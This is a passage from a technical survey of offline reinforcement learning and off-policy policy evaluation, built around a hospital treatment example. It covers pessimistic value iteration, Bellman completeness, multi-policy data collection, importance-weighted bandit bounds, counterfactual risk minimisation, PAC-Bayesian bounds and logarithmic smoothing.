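The second part of the penalty adds a term of order H²SC*/n. Bringing it below ε takes H²SC*/ε episodes, which is never more than H³SC*/ε² because ε is at most H. The full proof establishes this rate of H³SC*/ε² for every ε up to H, so the result requires no minimum log size. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on the rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

Some papers, including this one, write the rate as H⁴SC*/ε² because they count transitions instead of episodes, and each episode has H transitions. For the ward with C* = 5, the rate is 100 million patient-days or 10 million patients, which is the same amount of data.

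Earlier pessimistic methods needed more episodes. A 2021 version of VI-LCB by Tengyang Xie and colleagues required H² times as many, or a billion for the ward. One factor of H came from splitting the log into H parts, and the other came from a penalty based on Hoeffding's inequality. A second algorithm from the same work reached the optimal rate only for errors below about 1/H^2.5, which is 0.003 on the ward.

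S·C* is often, but not always, smaller than 1/d_m, the corresponding factor under all-policy coverage. If the best policy concentrates its visits on a few pairs, C* can be as large as 1/d_m, so S·C* can reach S/d_m. To avoid this, the theorem uses a clipped coefficient that caps d_t^(π*)(s,a) at 1/S. If the log covers the best policy, every denominator is at least d_m, so S times the clipped coefficient is at most 1/d_m, and the clipped rate is never worse than H³/(d_m ε²).

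Three versions of the ward's log illustrate the difference when ε = 0.1. In the first two, all 20 conditions occur equally often under the best policy, and each pair that policy uses has probability 0.01 in the log.

| Version of the log | With C* | With clipped C* | With 1/d_m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest pair has probability 0.005, and the best policy never uses it | 10 million | 10 million | 20 million |
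| Rarest pair has probability 10⁻⁷, and the best policy never uses it | 10 million | 10 million | 1 trillion |
| Rarest pair has probability 0.005, and on one day the best policy sends every patient there | 400 million | 20 million | 20 million |

In general, an analyst cannot estimate C* from the log. In an example from *Settling the Sample Complexity*, episodes have two steps, and the logging policy takes a certain first action with probability 1/n. C* is n if that action is the best one and close to 1 if it isn't. About 37% of logs don't contain the action, and an analyst with one of those logs can't tell which case applies. The hospital therefore cannot tell in advance whether its log is large enough. But VI-LCB doesn't need C* as an input, and it returns a lower bound on the value of the policy it selects. If that bound is higher than the value of current care, the hospital has evidence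 that the policy is an improvement.

The constants in the theorem are far too large for practical use. Its sufficient condition multiplies the rate by about 205,000, and the penalty constant c has to be at least 16. The paper's experiment used c = 0.05. It simulated a gambler who bets on coin flips with a 45% chance of winning and stops at 0 or 50 dollars. With small samples, VI-LCB had a lower loss than ordinary planning from every starting balance, and its loss shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√n. The experiment supports pessimism and the predicted rate, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the c it used, which is 320 times smaller than the required minimum.

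### State spaces too large to list

If a patient's state consists of dozens of measurements, hardly any state occurs twice in the log, so counting no longer works. A common solution is to choose a class F of functions f(s,a) and look for one that approximates Q^π(s,a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s if π chooses all later actions. Jiang and Xie analyse this approach for episodes that never end, with rewards discounted by γ per step. They treat the data as n independent transitions, whereas n was previously the number of episodes.

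For a function f, define

(T^π f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ f(s′,π) ],

where s′ is the next state and f(s′,π) is the average of f over the actions that π takes there. The difference f − T^π f is the Bellman residual. It is zero everywhere only for f = Q^π. If v_f^π is the policy's value according to f, then

v_f^π − v^π = E_(d^π)[ f − T^π f ] / (1 − γ),

where d^π gives the discounted share of time that π spends at each pair. Like the error identities for the plug-in estimator, this formula turns the error in the value into a sum of one-step errors.

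Finding a function with small residuals is hard because each record contains only one next state, not the average over possible next states. Suppose a patient becomes well or stays sick with equal probability, then scores 1 if well and 0 if sick. Ignoring discounting, the correct values are 0.5 on the first day, and 1 and 0 on the second. Each outcome recorded on the first day differs from 0.5 by 0.5, so with equally many records from both days, the average squared difference is 0.125. A wrong function with 0.5 on the first day, and 0.75 and 0.25 on the second, has an average of only 0.0625 because it understates how much the outcomes vary.

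The remedy is to estimate the unavoidable variation and subtract it. For each f, the algorithm also looks for the function g in F that best predicts r + γ·f(s′,π), and subtracts g's average squared error from f's. In the example, this makes the corrected score zero for the correct function and about 0.03 for the wrong one. But it works only if F contains the best predictor, T^π f. Bellman completeness is the assumption that it does:

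T^π f is in F for every f in F.

Bellman completeness is a stronger assumption than F containing Q^π. For example, suppose F contains only straight-line functions of body temperature. If both fever and hypothermia lead to poor outcomes, applying T^π to a straight line may give a curve, which is not in F. Adding curves to F may not help, because T^π could turn them into functions that are also outside F. In ordinary regression with enough data, enlarging the class never worsens the fit, but enlarging F can make the violation of Bellman completeness worse. The assumption holds in some structured problems, such as linear Markov decision processes, whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

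Let C_π be the largest ratio between d^π(s,a) and the frequency of (s,a) in the data. For a single policy, Jiang and Xie bound the average residual under d^π by its root mean square, then move from d^π to the data distribution, which costs a factor of √C_π. The result, with V_max as the largest possible total reward and c as a constant, is

|v̂^π − v^π| ≤ c · V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C_π · log(|F|/δ) / n ).

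The number of states does not appear. If the assumption holds for every policy in Π, a union bound gives a uniform version:

|v̂^π − v^π| ≤ c · V_max/(1 − γ) · √( max C_π · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ) for every π in Π,

where the maximum is over the policies in Π. For an infinite class, a suitable measure of its size replaces |Π|.

The largest coefficient can be enormous for every possible data distribution. Suppose each sequence of actions leads to a different final state. With A actions and H steps, there are A^H final states, so any data distribution gives at least one of them probability at most A^(−H), and the largest C_π is at least A^H. For five actions and ten steps, that is about 9.8 million. However, if the transition probabilities have a low-rank structure with d dimensions, some data distribution keeps every C_π at or below A·d, though a historical log may not have that distribution.

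### Pessimism with approximate values

Subtracting the one-policy error bound from each estimate would replace the largest C_π with that of a single good policy. However, C_π depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the analyst can't compute this width. Jiang and Xie describe a way around the problem. For each policy π, keep every function in F whose corrected score is below a threshold. With high probability, this set contains Q^π for all policies at once. The lowest value that any function in the set assigns to π is then a lower confidence bound. The learner chooses the policy with the highest one, and for any policy π in the class,

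v^π − v^π̂ ≤ c · V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C_π · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ).

The logarithm still contains |Π| because the lower bounds must hold for all policies simultaneously. A variant that uses a class of transition models instead of value functions removes |Π|, because fitting a model doesn't depend on the policy. The same is true of the plug-in estimator.

This result also needs weaker assumptions than the uniform bound. Bellman completeness has to hold only for the comparison policy π, to keep its interval narrow. For every other policy, F only has to contain that policy's Q-function, so that its lower bound is valid.

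Searching all of Π is usually impractical. Jiang and Xie describe a faster algorithm that alternates between finding the most pessimistic function for the current policy and shifting the policy towards actions to which this function assigns high values. The algorithm requires Bellman completeness for every policy it might produce. Versions with neural networks fit the values differently, and the guarantee does not cover them.

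Many practical algorithms instead approximate only Q*, the value function of the best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that learning is not always possible in this setting, even if F contains Q*, F satisfies Bellman completeness for the best policy's equation, and the data cover the best policy.

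In their example, the agent first chooses between two actions with average rewards of 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ. The better action leads to one of many states in group B, and the other to one of many states in group A. Each group leads to its own final state, where the agent can take three actions. The log contains only one of them, a safe action that gives a reward of 1 after group B and 0 after group A. After group A, one of the two unrecorded actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −2.

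The best policy takes the better first action and then the safe one, and the log covers both. But the highest achievable future reward is 1 in either group, so every function in F assigns the same value to all the states in both groups and does not show which group a state belongs to. The learner needs about 1/Δ² samples to detect the difference in the first rewards. Alternatively, it can wait until the same intermediate state turns up in records of both its incoming and outgoing transitions, which takes about √S samples. Until then, guessing the first action and playing safe afterwards loses about 1/2 on average, however small Δ is. The lower bound for a loss of ε is of order

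(1/ε) · min{ √S, 1/Δ² }

samples. Since S can be arbitrarily large and Δ arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough. Recording full episodes doesn't remove the problem, because a modified example then needs a number of episodes that can grow exponentially with H.

This is consistent with Jiang and Xie's positive result, which requires F to contain Q^π for every policy in the class. The example does not meet that requirement, because a policy that always plays safe earns nothing after group A and no function in F reflects that.

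Liu and colleagues also identify extra conditions that make learning possible. One is a clear gap in every state between the values of the best and second-best actions. Another is a term in the objective that penalises departures from a reference policy. With this term, they reduce the dependence on the error from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². A third condition applies to continuous actions and requires the value to fall fast enough on either side of the best action.

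They also show that the order of the pessimistic steps matters. Suppose the data leave two possibilities for actions x and y: either x is worth 1 and y is worth 0, or x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. Some methods for approximating Q* first select the possibility with the lower optimal value, which is the second, and then take its best action, y. This loses 1 if the first possibility is true. With the pessimism inequality, we instead compare the worst case of each action, 0.49 for x and 0 for y, and choose x, which loses at most 0.02.

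### Collecting data for a known list of policies

If a hospital can still decide how to collect data, it can design a logging policy that covers all K policies it wants to evaluate. The simplest plan is to run a separate trial for each policy, but then the number of episodes grows in proportion to K. A shared log can require fewer episodes when the policies overlap.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, look for the logging policy that minimises the sum of the variances of the K importance-weighted estimates. For a single decision where action a has a known, fixed reward q(a), the best logging probabilities are proportional to

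√( Σ_k π_k(a)² · q(a)² ).

For example, suppose treatment X returns 0.5 and treatment Y returns 1. One policy gives X with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.6. The formula gives X a logging probability of 0.53. Compared with running each policy separately, the variance per record falls from 0.040 to 0.028 for the first policy and from 0.060 to 0.019 for the second. Each record is also used to evaluate both policies, so the hospital needs fewer than half as many records in total.

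The paper extends the method to several steps and proves that, if the policies are similar enough, the required number of samples doesn't grow with K. The similarity condition is stricter than necessary, since it fails in this example even though both variances fall. A more practical difficulty is that the best logging probabilities depend on the rewards, which the hospital is trying to learn, so it has to use earlier data to set those probabilities.

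Minimising the sum of the variances can still leave one policy with a poor estimate, whereas a uniform guarantee has to control the largest error. *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (Russo and Pacchiano, 2025) does this for a finite number of states, a list of deterministic policies and several reward functions. Its algorithm adjusts its data collection as it learns. The number of samples it needs depends on the hardest combination of policy and reward function, not on the sum over all combinations. A combination is hard if the data seldom include a state-action pair after which the value of the next state can differ greatly from its expectation. The frequency of that pair plays the same role as d_m, except that the analyst can increase it.

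Their method is optimal up to a constant factor as δ approaches zero, which is weaker than a bound for a given number of samples. The method also assumes that the system can always get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible events such as a patient's death.

*Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (Dragazis, Chen and Pacchiano, October 2026) gives a finite-sample bound for one-step problems with any number of states. It assumes that the average reward is a linear function of d known features of the patient and the treatment. Finding out which treatment a policy would choose is easy, whereas observing the outcome requires treating someone. The algorithm therefore first finds the treatments that all K policies would choose for the same set of patients, without treating anyone, and uses them to choose a mixture of the policies. It then treats patients according to that mixture and fits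 one linear model to all the outcomes.

The algorithm chooses the mixture to make the most uncertain of the K estimates as precise as possible. Let φ_k be the average feature vector under policy k, and Σ the average of φφᵀ in the collected data, where φ is the feature vector of one record. The uncertainty of policy k is then proportional to φ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ_k, which is also a measure of coverage that Jiang and Xie use for linear value functions. Let ρ* be the smallest value that a mixture can achieve for the worst policy on the list. With the bounds on features, rewards and noise as constants, the number of outcomes needed for an error of at most ε on all K policies is of order

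max(1, ρ*) · log K / ε².

Dragazis and colleagues prove that ρ* is at most d, however many policies are on the list. With one condition, five treatments and one feature per treatment, ρ* is 1 if all the policies are identical, and close to 5 if each of five policies almost always gives a different treatment. For a list of 1,000 policies, ρ* is still at most 5, whereas running 1,000 separate trials would multiply the number of outcomes by 1,000. The algorithm's sample sizes include constants as large as 32,768, so the savings are clearer in the rate than in a study of realistic size.

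The method doesn't extend directly to problems with several steps, because a policy's choices affect which states come later, and knowing what it would choose for the current patients doesn't tell us what those states will be. For finite state spaces, Dragazis and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Chen, Pacchiano and Paschalidis that first roughly estimates how often each policy visits each state-action pair, then uses the estimates to design the data collection. Dragazis and colleagues leave open how to do this for linear Markov decision processes, and whether ρ* is also a lower bound on the number of outcomes needed in the one-step problem.

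## One-step decisions with a restricted policy class

When an episode has only one step, a policy cannot affect later states, so an analyst can evaluate it without estimating transition probabilities. This setting is usually called the contextual bandit. Suppose a hospital takes ten measurements from each new patient, which form the context x, and gives one of K = 5 treatments. The logging policy chooses treatment a with probability μ(a|x), and the hospital records a single score as the reward r, between 0 and 1.

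The measurements vary continuously, so counting fails here too. An analyst can restrict the policy class, for example to short decision trees, instead of choosing a class of value functions. This requires no assumption about how the score depends on the measurements. Hospitals and governments often want such restrictions anyway, to keep a policy affordable, fair or easy to explain.

### The importance-weighted estimate

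For a deterministic policy π, the importance-weighted estimate is

v̂^π = (1/n) Σ_i 1{a_i = π(x_i)} · r_i / μ(a_i|x_i).

The indicator 1{…} is 1 if patient i received the treatment that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise. If the logging policy gives that treatment to one in five patients like i, each patient who received it counts five times. In expectation, the probability of a match cancels the weight, so the estimate is unbiased as long as that probability is never zero. For a randomised policy, π(a_i|x_i) replaces the indicator.

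The estimate can still be wrong if doctors chose treatments partly for unrecorded reasons that also affect the outcome. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, assume a limit on how far such hidden factors can shift the odds of treatment, then choose the policy with the best worst-case value. For a US job-training programme, the standard method recommended training nearly everyone. As they allowed for more hidden influence, their method shifted to selective policies that favoured people with more education but lower previous earnings.

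Without hidden factors, a fixed-policy bound follows from Bernstein's inequality. Let μ_min be the smallest logging probability of any treatment for any patient. Each term of the estimate is at most 1/μ_min, and its variance is also at most 1/μ_min, because a weight of 1/μ occurs only with probability μ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|v̂^π − v^π| ≤ √( 2 ln(2/δ) / (n·μ_min) ) + ln(2/δ) / (3n·μ_min).

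With 10,000 patients, δ = 0.05 and equally likely treatments, this margin is 0.061. If one treatment has a logging probability of 1%, the margin for a policy that may use it is 0.28. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the variance, would give 1.36, more than the range of the reward.

### From one policy to infinitely many

For a finite class, the union bound replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2|Π|/δ). For example, a decision tree of depth two assigns each patient a treatment based on the answers to two yes-or-no questions, such as whether their temperature is above 38.5 °C. The second question may depend on the first answer, so a tree contains three questions and has four endpoints, each with a treatment. With ten measurements, 100 possible cut-offs for each, and five treatments, there are 1,000 possible questions and at most 1,000³ × 5⁴, or about 6 × 10¹¹, trees.

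Depth-three trees contain seven questions and eight treatments, which gives about 4 × 10²⁶ possibilities. With equally likely treatments and δ = 0.05, an error of at most 0.1 requires:

| Policies covered | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| One policy fixed in advance | 3,800 |
| All depth-two trees | 31,900 |
| All depth-three trees | 67,100 |

The policy class has to be restricted. Suppose the treatments have no effect and the average score is 0.5. An unrestricted class contains a policy that prescribes to every recorded patient the treatment they received. Every record then matches and counts five times, so the policy's estimated value is 2.5, although its true value is 0.5 and no policy can have a value above 1. Collecting data on more patients doesn't help, because the class contains such a policy for every log.

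If the cut-offs can be any number, even the class of depth-two trees is infinite, but it cannot match every possible pattern of treatments in a long log. For two treatments, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this limit as the largest number of patients to whom the class can assign the treatments in every possible combination. The class of rules that give treatment X above some temperature and Y below it has dimension 1, because no such rule can give X to the cooler of two patients and Y to the warmer. The class of rules that compare a weighted sum of ten measurements with a cut-off has dimension 11.

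The Natarajan dimension extends the VC dimension to more than two treatments. A policy class shatters a set of patients if there are two treatment assignments, f₁ and f₂, that differ for every patient in the set and, for every subset, some policy in the class follows f₁ on the subset and f₂ on the rest. The dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters. With two treatments, it equals the VC dimension. Researchers have found finite upper bounds on d for linear rules, decision trees, random forests and neural networks.

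By a counting lemma, a class of dimension d can produce at most n^d · K^(2d) different lists of treatments for any n patients. To prove a uniform bound, one compares the log with an imaginary second log of the same size. For the patients in these two logs, an infinite class produces only finitely many lists, so the union bound can be applied to the lists. The resulting bound has d·ln(nK²) in place of ln|Π|, up to constants. For linear rules with ten measurements, two treatments and 100,000 patients, d is 11 and this term is 11 × ln(400,000), or about 142, the same as for a finite class of about 4 × 10⁶¹ policies.

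### Counterfactual risk minimisation

For several years, the usual learning method was to cap large importance weights and choose the policy with the highest weighted estimate. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, pointed out that these estimates are much more precise for some policies than for others. Suppose the logging policy gives treatment X to 90% of patients and Y to 10%, and each works half the time. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is 0.017 for the policy that always gives X and 0.069 for the one that always gives Y. The winner's curse is therefore worse for policies that favor treatments the logging policy rarely gave.

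They therefore proved a uniform bound whose width depends on the policy. Let v̂_M^π be the estimate with all weights capped at M, and Var_π the sample variance of its n terms. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every π in Π,

v^π ≥ v̂_M^π − √( 18·Var_π·q / n ) − 15·M·q / (n − 1).

Here q = ln(10N/δ), where N is a covering number. This is roughly the number of representative policies needed for every policy in the class to behave almost like one of them on any 2n records. A covering number suits randomised policies, whose probabilities can differ by tiny amounts. Such bounds are called empirical Bernstein bounds because they use the observed variance instead of the unknown true variance.

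When rewards are non-negative, capping the weights can only lower the estimate, so the lower bound remains valid. The sign of the rewards also affects how a policy that never matches a logged treatment is ranked. If the hospital recorded harm as −1 and no harm as 0, such a policy would have an estimate of 0, the best possible, and a sample variance of zero. With rewards between 0 and 1, an estimate of 0 is the worst possible.

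The last term of the bound is the same for every policy and doesn't affect the choice. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore maximise

v̂_M^π − λ·√( Var_π / n ),

and choose λ and M with the help of held-out data. This is a form of pessimism, which they called counterfactual risk minimisation.

POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models) searches among policies whose probabilities are proportional to e^(w·φ(x,a)), where φ(x,a) is a list of features and w is a list of weights. The square root of the variance in the penalty isn't a sum over records, so a program can't minimize it a few records at a time. POEM replaces it with an upper bound that is such a sum and equals it at the current w. After each pass through the data, POEM recalculates the bound at the new w.

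Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. The logging policy was a classifier trained on 5% of the data. For each guess, the log recorded how many labels were wrong, but not which ones. The table shows the average number of wrong labels per item for two search methods, a batch method that uses all records at each step and a stochastic one that uses 100.

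| Dataset | Logging policy | Batch, no penalty | Batch, penalty | Stochastic, no penalty | Stochastic, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 1.519 | 1.143 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 4.614 | 4.517 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 3.023 | 2.522 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 1.118 | 0.996 |

The variance penalty reduced the error in all eight comparisons, but the search method sometimes mattered more. On the Scene data, switching from the stochastic to the batch method without the penalty removed 0.33 errors per item, and adding the penalty then removed only another 0.025. A classifier with access to all the correct labels made far fewer errors, ranging from 0.22 per item on LYRL to 2.82 on Yeast. When the logging policy rarely varied its guesses, POEM did no better than always making the logging policy's most likely guess.

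### Bounds without a minimum logging probability

Capping introduces a bias that may also affect the best policy. Without capping, the usual Bernstein bounds contain a term proportional to the largest possible weight, so they are useless if a logging probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, removed both the cap and the requirement that every treatment have some minimum logging probability.

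Let p_i = μ(π(x_i)|x_i) be the logging probability of the treatment that π prescribes for patient i. The width of a policy's interval depends on the largest of three quantities:

V_s(π) = (1/n) · √( Σ_i 1{a_i = π(x_i)} / p_i² ),

V_p(π) = (1/n) · √( Σ_i 1 / p_i ),

V_h(π) = (1/n) · ( Σ_i 1 / p_i³ )^(1/4).

V_s measures the size of the observed weights. On its own it would be misleading, because it is zero for a policy whose treatments never appear in the log. V_p corrects this by including every patient, whether or not their treatment matched the policy's. V_h allows for random variation in V_s and is usually the smallest of the three.

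If V(π) is the largest of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|v̂^π − v^π| ≤ β·V(π) for every π in Π, where β = 10·√( 2·(d·ln(nK²) + ln(16/δ)) ).

This is a generalised empirical Bernstein bound. The proof again compares the log with a hypothetical second log, so each record contributes a difference that is equally likely to be positive or negative. A sum of numbers with random signs rarely exceeds a few times the square root of the sum of their squares, however unequal the numbers are. A single very large weight therefore widens the interval for the policies that use it, but the bound still holds.

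By the pessimism inequality, choosing the policy with the highest lower bound loses at most 2β·V(π*) compared with the best policy π*. If every treatment that π* prescribes has a logging probability of at least C, the loss is of order √(d/(nC)), up to logarithmic factors. In 2018, Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov proved a similar rate for choosing the policy with the highest estimate, but with the smallest logging probability of any treatment in place of C. If C is 0.2 and that smallest probability is 0.001, the new rate requires 1/200 as many patients for the same bound.

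Jin and colleagues also give a lower bound of 0.12·√(d/(nC)) on the average loss in the worst case, so the rate cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors. However, the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ greatly. For linear rules with ten measurements, two equally likely treatments and a loss of at most 0.1, the upper bound requires about 34 million patients, while the lower bound only shows that at least about 32 are needed. In practice, Jin and colleagues choose β by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets part of the log aside for testing.

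The theorem also requires exact logging probabilities, which online platforms can store. When the probabilities are estimated, as with doctors' treatment choices, the error is largest for the treatments that doctors rarely gave. How to include this error in the width is an open problem.

A version of the theorem covers logs from a policy that changed as results came in, such as a trial that gradually dropped treatments that seemed to fail. The loss still shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, if the probabilities of the treatments that π* prescribes stay above a positive constant, even if the probabilities of other treatments fall towards zero.

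### Outcomes other than the average

A hospital may care more about its worst outcomes than about the average. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, estimate the whole distribution of rewards under each policy from the weighted share of outcomes below each reward level. A bound on the error of this estimated distribution then applies to any risk measure that changes by at most L times the largest difference between two distribution functions. For rewards between 0 and 1, L is 1 for the average and 10 for the average over an extreme tenth of outcomes.

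Their theorems also show what uniformity costs for a single estimator. Let σ_π be the root mean square of 1/p_i, with patients whose p_i is zero counting as zero, and let r_π be the share of such patients. For one policy fixed in advance, the error of the distribution is at most

(σ_π + 1)·√( 8 ln(8/δ) / n ) + r_π,

and for all policies at once it is at most

(σ_π + 2)·√( 8·[ ln(20/δ) + d·ln(nK²) ] / n ) + r_π.

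With 100,000 patients, two equally likely treatments and linear rules based on ten measurements, these bounds are 0.06 and 0.44.

Wan and colleagues conclude that optimising a general risk measure is statistically no harder than optimising the average, which is true only of the convergence rate. Their bound on the loss is proportional to L, so the same guarantee requires about 100 times as many patients for the extreme tenth as for the average.

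The term r_π keeps the interval finite when a policy prescribes treatments that the logging policy never gave. If the policy does this for 3% of patients, the interval widens by 0.03, whereas Jin and colleagues give such a policy an estimate of minus infinity. The same correction works for an average, since the missing rewards must lie between 0 and 1, although Wan and colleagues attribute this advantage to estimating the whole distribution.

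### A divergence in place of class size

PAC-Bayesian bounds avoid counting policies altogether. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The analyst fixes a prior, a probability distribution P over deterministic policies, before seeing the outcomes. After seeing them, the analyst may choose any other distribution Q. For each new patient, the hospital draws a policy from Q and follows it, which amounts to using one randomised policy, π_Q. The cost of choosing Q after seeing the data depends on its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior,

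KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln( Q(π) / P(π) ) ].

If P is uniform over a million policies and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, the same as the logarithm in a union bound. If Q is instead uniform over the best 1% of the policies, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6, whether the class has a million policies or a trillion. Other things equal, bounds of this kind are therefore tighter when Q is spread over many policies than when it picks out a single one.

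A single inequality makes the bound hold for every Q. For any function f of the policy,

E_Q[ f(π) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[ e^(f(π)) ].

The last term doesn't depend on Q, so if f measures the estimation error, we only need to bound one average over the prior to get a result that holds for all distributions Q at once.

London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, applied this method to logged one-step data. They centred the prior on the logging policy, which is legitimate because that policy existed before the data were logged. If P and Q are normal distributions over the weights w, with the same standard deviation s in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2s². The penalty therefore grows as the learner moves away from the logging policy, and it doesn't depend directly on the number of weights.

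In their experiments, whenever the logging policy was better than random choice, this penalty did better than the common one that pulls all weights towards zero. It was competitive with the variance penalty in POEM and took less computation. Their bound isn't always tighter, though. As London and Sandler acknowledge, it depends on the average size of the error instead of its variance, and the variance is sometimes smaller.

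### Logarithmic smoothing

The estimator itself can also be designed to make the bound simple. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, write z_i for the weighted reward of patient i, the quantity that importance weighting averages, and replace the average with

v̂_λ^π = (1/n) Σ_i (1/λ) · ln(1 + λ·z_i).

When λ·z_i is small, the logarithm hardly changes z_i, but it shrinks large values. With λ = 0.01, a weighted reward of 10 becomes 9.5, and one of 1,000 becomes 240.

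We can derive a lower confidence bound in a few lines. The exponential of n·λ·v̂_λ^π is the product of the factors 1 + λ·z_i. For a fixed policy these are independent, and each has expectation 1 + λ·v^π, so

E[ e^(n·λ·v̂_λ^π) ] = (1 + λ·v^π)^n ≤ e^(n·λ·v^π).

Hence e^(n·λ·(v̂_λ^π − v^π)) has expectation at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with expectation at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

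v^π ≥ v̂_λ^π − ln(1/δ) / (λn).

This holds however large the weights are. For a finite class, the union bound changes the penalty to ln(|Π|/δ)/(λn). Because this penalty is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest smoothed estimate also has the highest lower bound, so maximising the estimate is already pessimistic.

The estimator already includes the part of the penalty that differs between policies. Suppose three treatments each work half the time, but their logging probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.001. With λ = 0.01, their smoothed estimates average 0.497, 0.477 and 0.12. For moderate weights, smoothing lowers the estimate by about λ/2 times the average squared weighted reward, so it resembles a variance penalty.

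Using a single λ for all policies can loosen the bound on the loss. Let S be the average of z²/(1 + λz) for the best policy. If λ is √(2 ln(2|Π|/δ)/n), the loss is at most (1 + S) times that square root. With the ideal λ for the best policy, the factor would be about 2√S instead of 1 + S. If S is 100, that is about 20 instead of 101. But the ideal λ depends on S, which is unknown in advance because the best policy is unknown.

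Sakhi and colleagues object to covering numbers and similar measures of class size because they differ from class to class, are often impossible to compute, and usually have only loose upper bounds. With logarithmic smoothing, the learner can choose a policy without knowing the class size, because the penalty is the same for every policy, but the hospital can't calculate a guaranteed value for that policy without it. In Jin and colleagues' method, the class size also affects the choice, because β multiplies a width that differs between policies.

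A PAC-Bayesian version solves this problem because the analyst can compute the divergence. Setting f(π) = n·λ·(v̂_λ^π − v^π) in the earlier inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

v^(π_Q) ≥ E_Q[ v̂_λ^π ] − ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (λn) for every Q.

With 10,000 patients, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.03 for one fixed policy, 0.30 for the finite class of depth-two trees, and 0.075 for a distribution Q centred three standard deviations from the prior's centre. If the five treatments are equally likely and the policy's value is 0.5, smoothing lowers the estimate by about another 0.01. For the same Q, London and Sandler's bound is about 0.29 below the estimate. The guarantee applies to the randomised policy π_Q, not to the single policy at the centre of Q.

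To test these bounds, Sakhi and colleagues turned classification datasets into logs, with labels as actions and higher average rewards for correct guesses. They compared smoothing with the bound of Swaminathan and Joachims and with implicit exploration, a method that adds a small constant to every logging probability. On a dataset called kropt, the guaranteed value of a good policy was the following share of its true value:

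| Records | Capped weights, empirical Bernstein | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2,048 | 55.9% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| 16,384 | 86.2% | 95.9% | 96.5% |

Most of the improvement over the 2015 bound had therefore already come from implicit exploration. For any policy and λ, the smoothing bound is at least as tight as the implicit exploration bound, but here the two differ by about one percentage point.

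In 110 further tests, the task was to choose among four policies, including the logging policy. Ordinary importance weighting sometimes chose a policy worse than the logging policy, while logarithmic smoothing never did. In 200 learning tests with the PAC-Bayesian version, the learned policies on average closed 37% of the gap between the logging policy and a perfect reward, and the bound guaranteed 26%.

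### Repeated deployment and very many actions

Companies usually deploy a learned policy, log its results and train again on all the data. Later records then depend on earlier ones, which determined the policy that was running. Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, extended the PAC-Bayesian bound to this case. Each record's weight uses the policy that was running when it was logged. Given all earlier records, the factor 1 + λ·z_i still has expectation 1 + λ·v^π, so the expected value of the exponential in the proof does not grow as records are added. Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for such processes, then gives a bound that holds after every update and for every Q at once.

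They tested the method on two sets of images, where the policy guesses what an image shows. A correct guess earns a reward with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. The total number of guesses was the same however often the policy changed:

| Number of deployments | Average reward, MNIST (10 labels) | Average reward, CIFAR100 (100 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.344 |
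| 10 | 0.782 | 0.406 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.508 |

The first deployment chose labels at random, which wastes most of the data when there are 100 labels. A modified estimator raised the final reward on CIFAR100 to 0.558. In theory, the modified version also learns faster as the number of deployments grows. This requires that the best action be clearly better than the second-best in at least some share of contexts, and that every deployed policy give the best action some minimum probability in every context.

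Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, found that with very many actions, the main obstacle is the search for a good policy, not the accuracy of the estimates. Better estimators reduce only Δ in the bound 2Δ + ε_opt on the loss, so improving the search may help more than tightening the bounds on estimation error.

The search can stall with the exponential policies used in POEM. It moves the policy parameters w in the direction that raises the estimate fastest, and each record influences that direction in proportion to π(a_i|x_i), the current policy's probability of the logged action. If that probability is one in a million, even a record with an excellent outcome has almost no influence, unless the logging policy also took the action very rarely.

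Aouali instead recommends maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, which removes the factor π(a_i|x_i). This sum no longer estimates the policy's value, but it consistently produced better policies than sophisticated estimators on datasets with up to a million actions.

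## Multi-step problems with many states: measuring the size of a policy class

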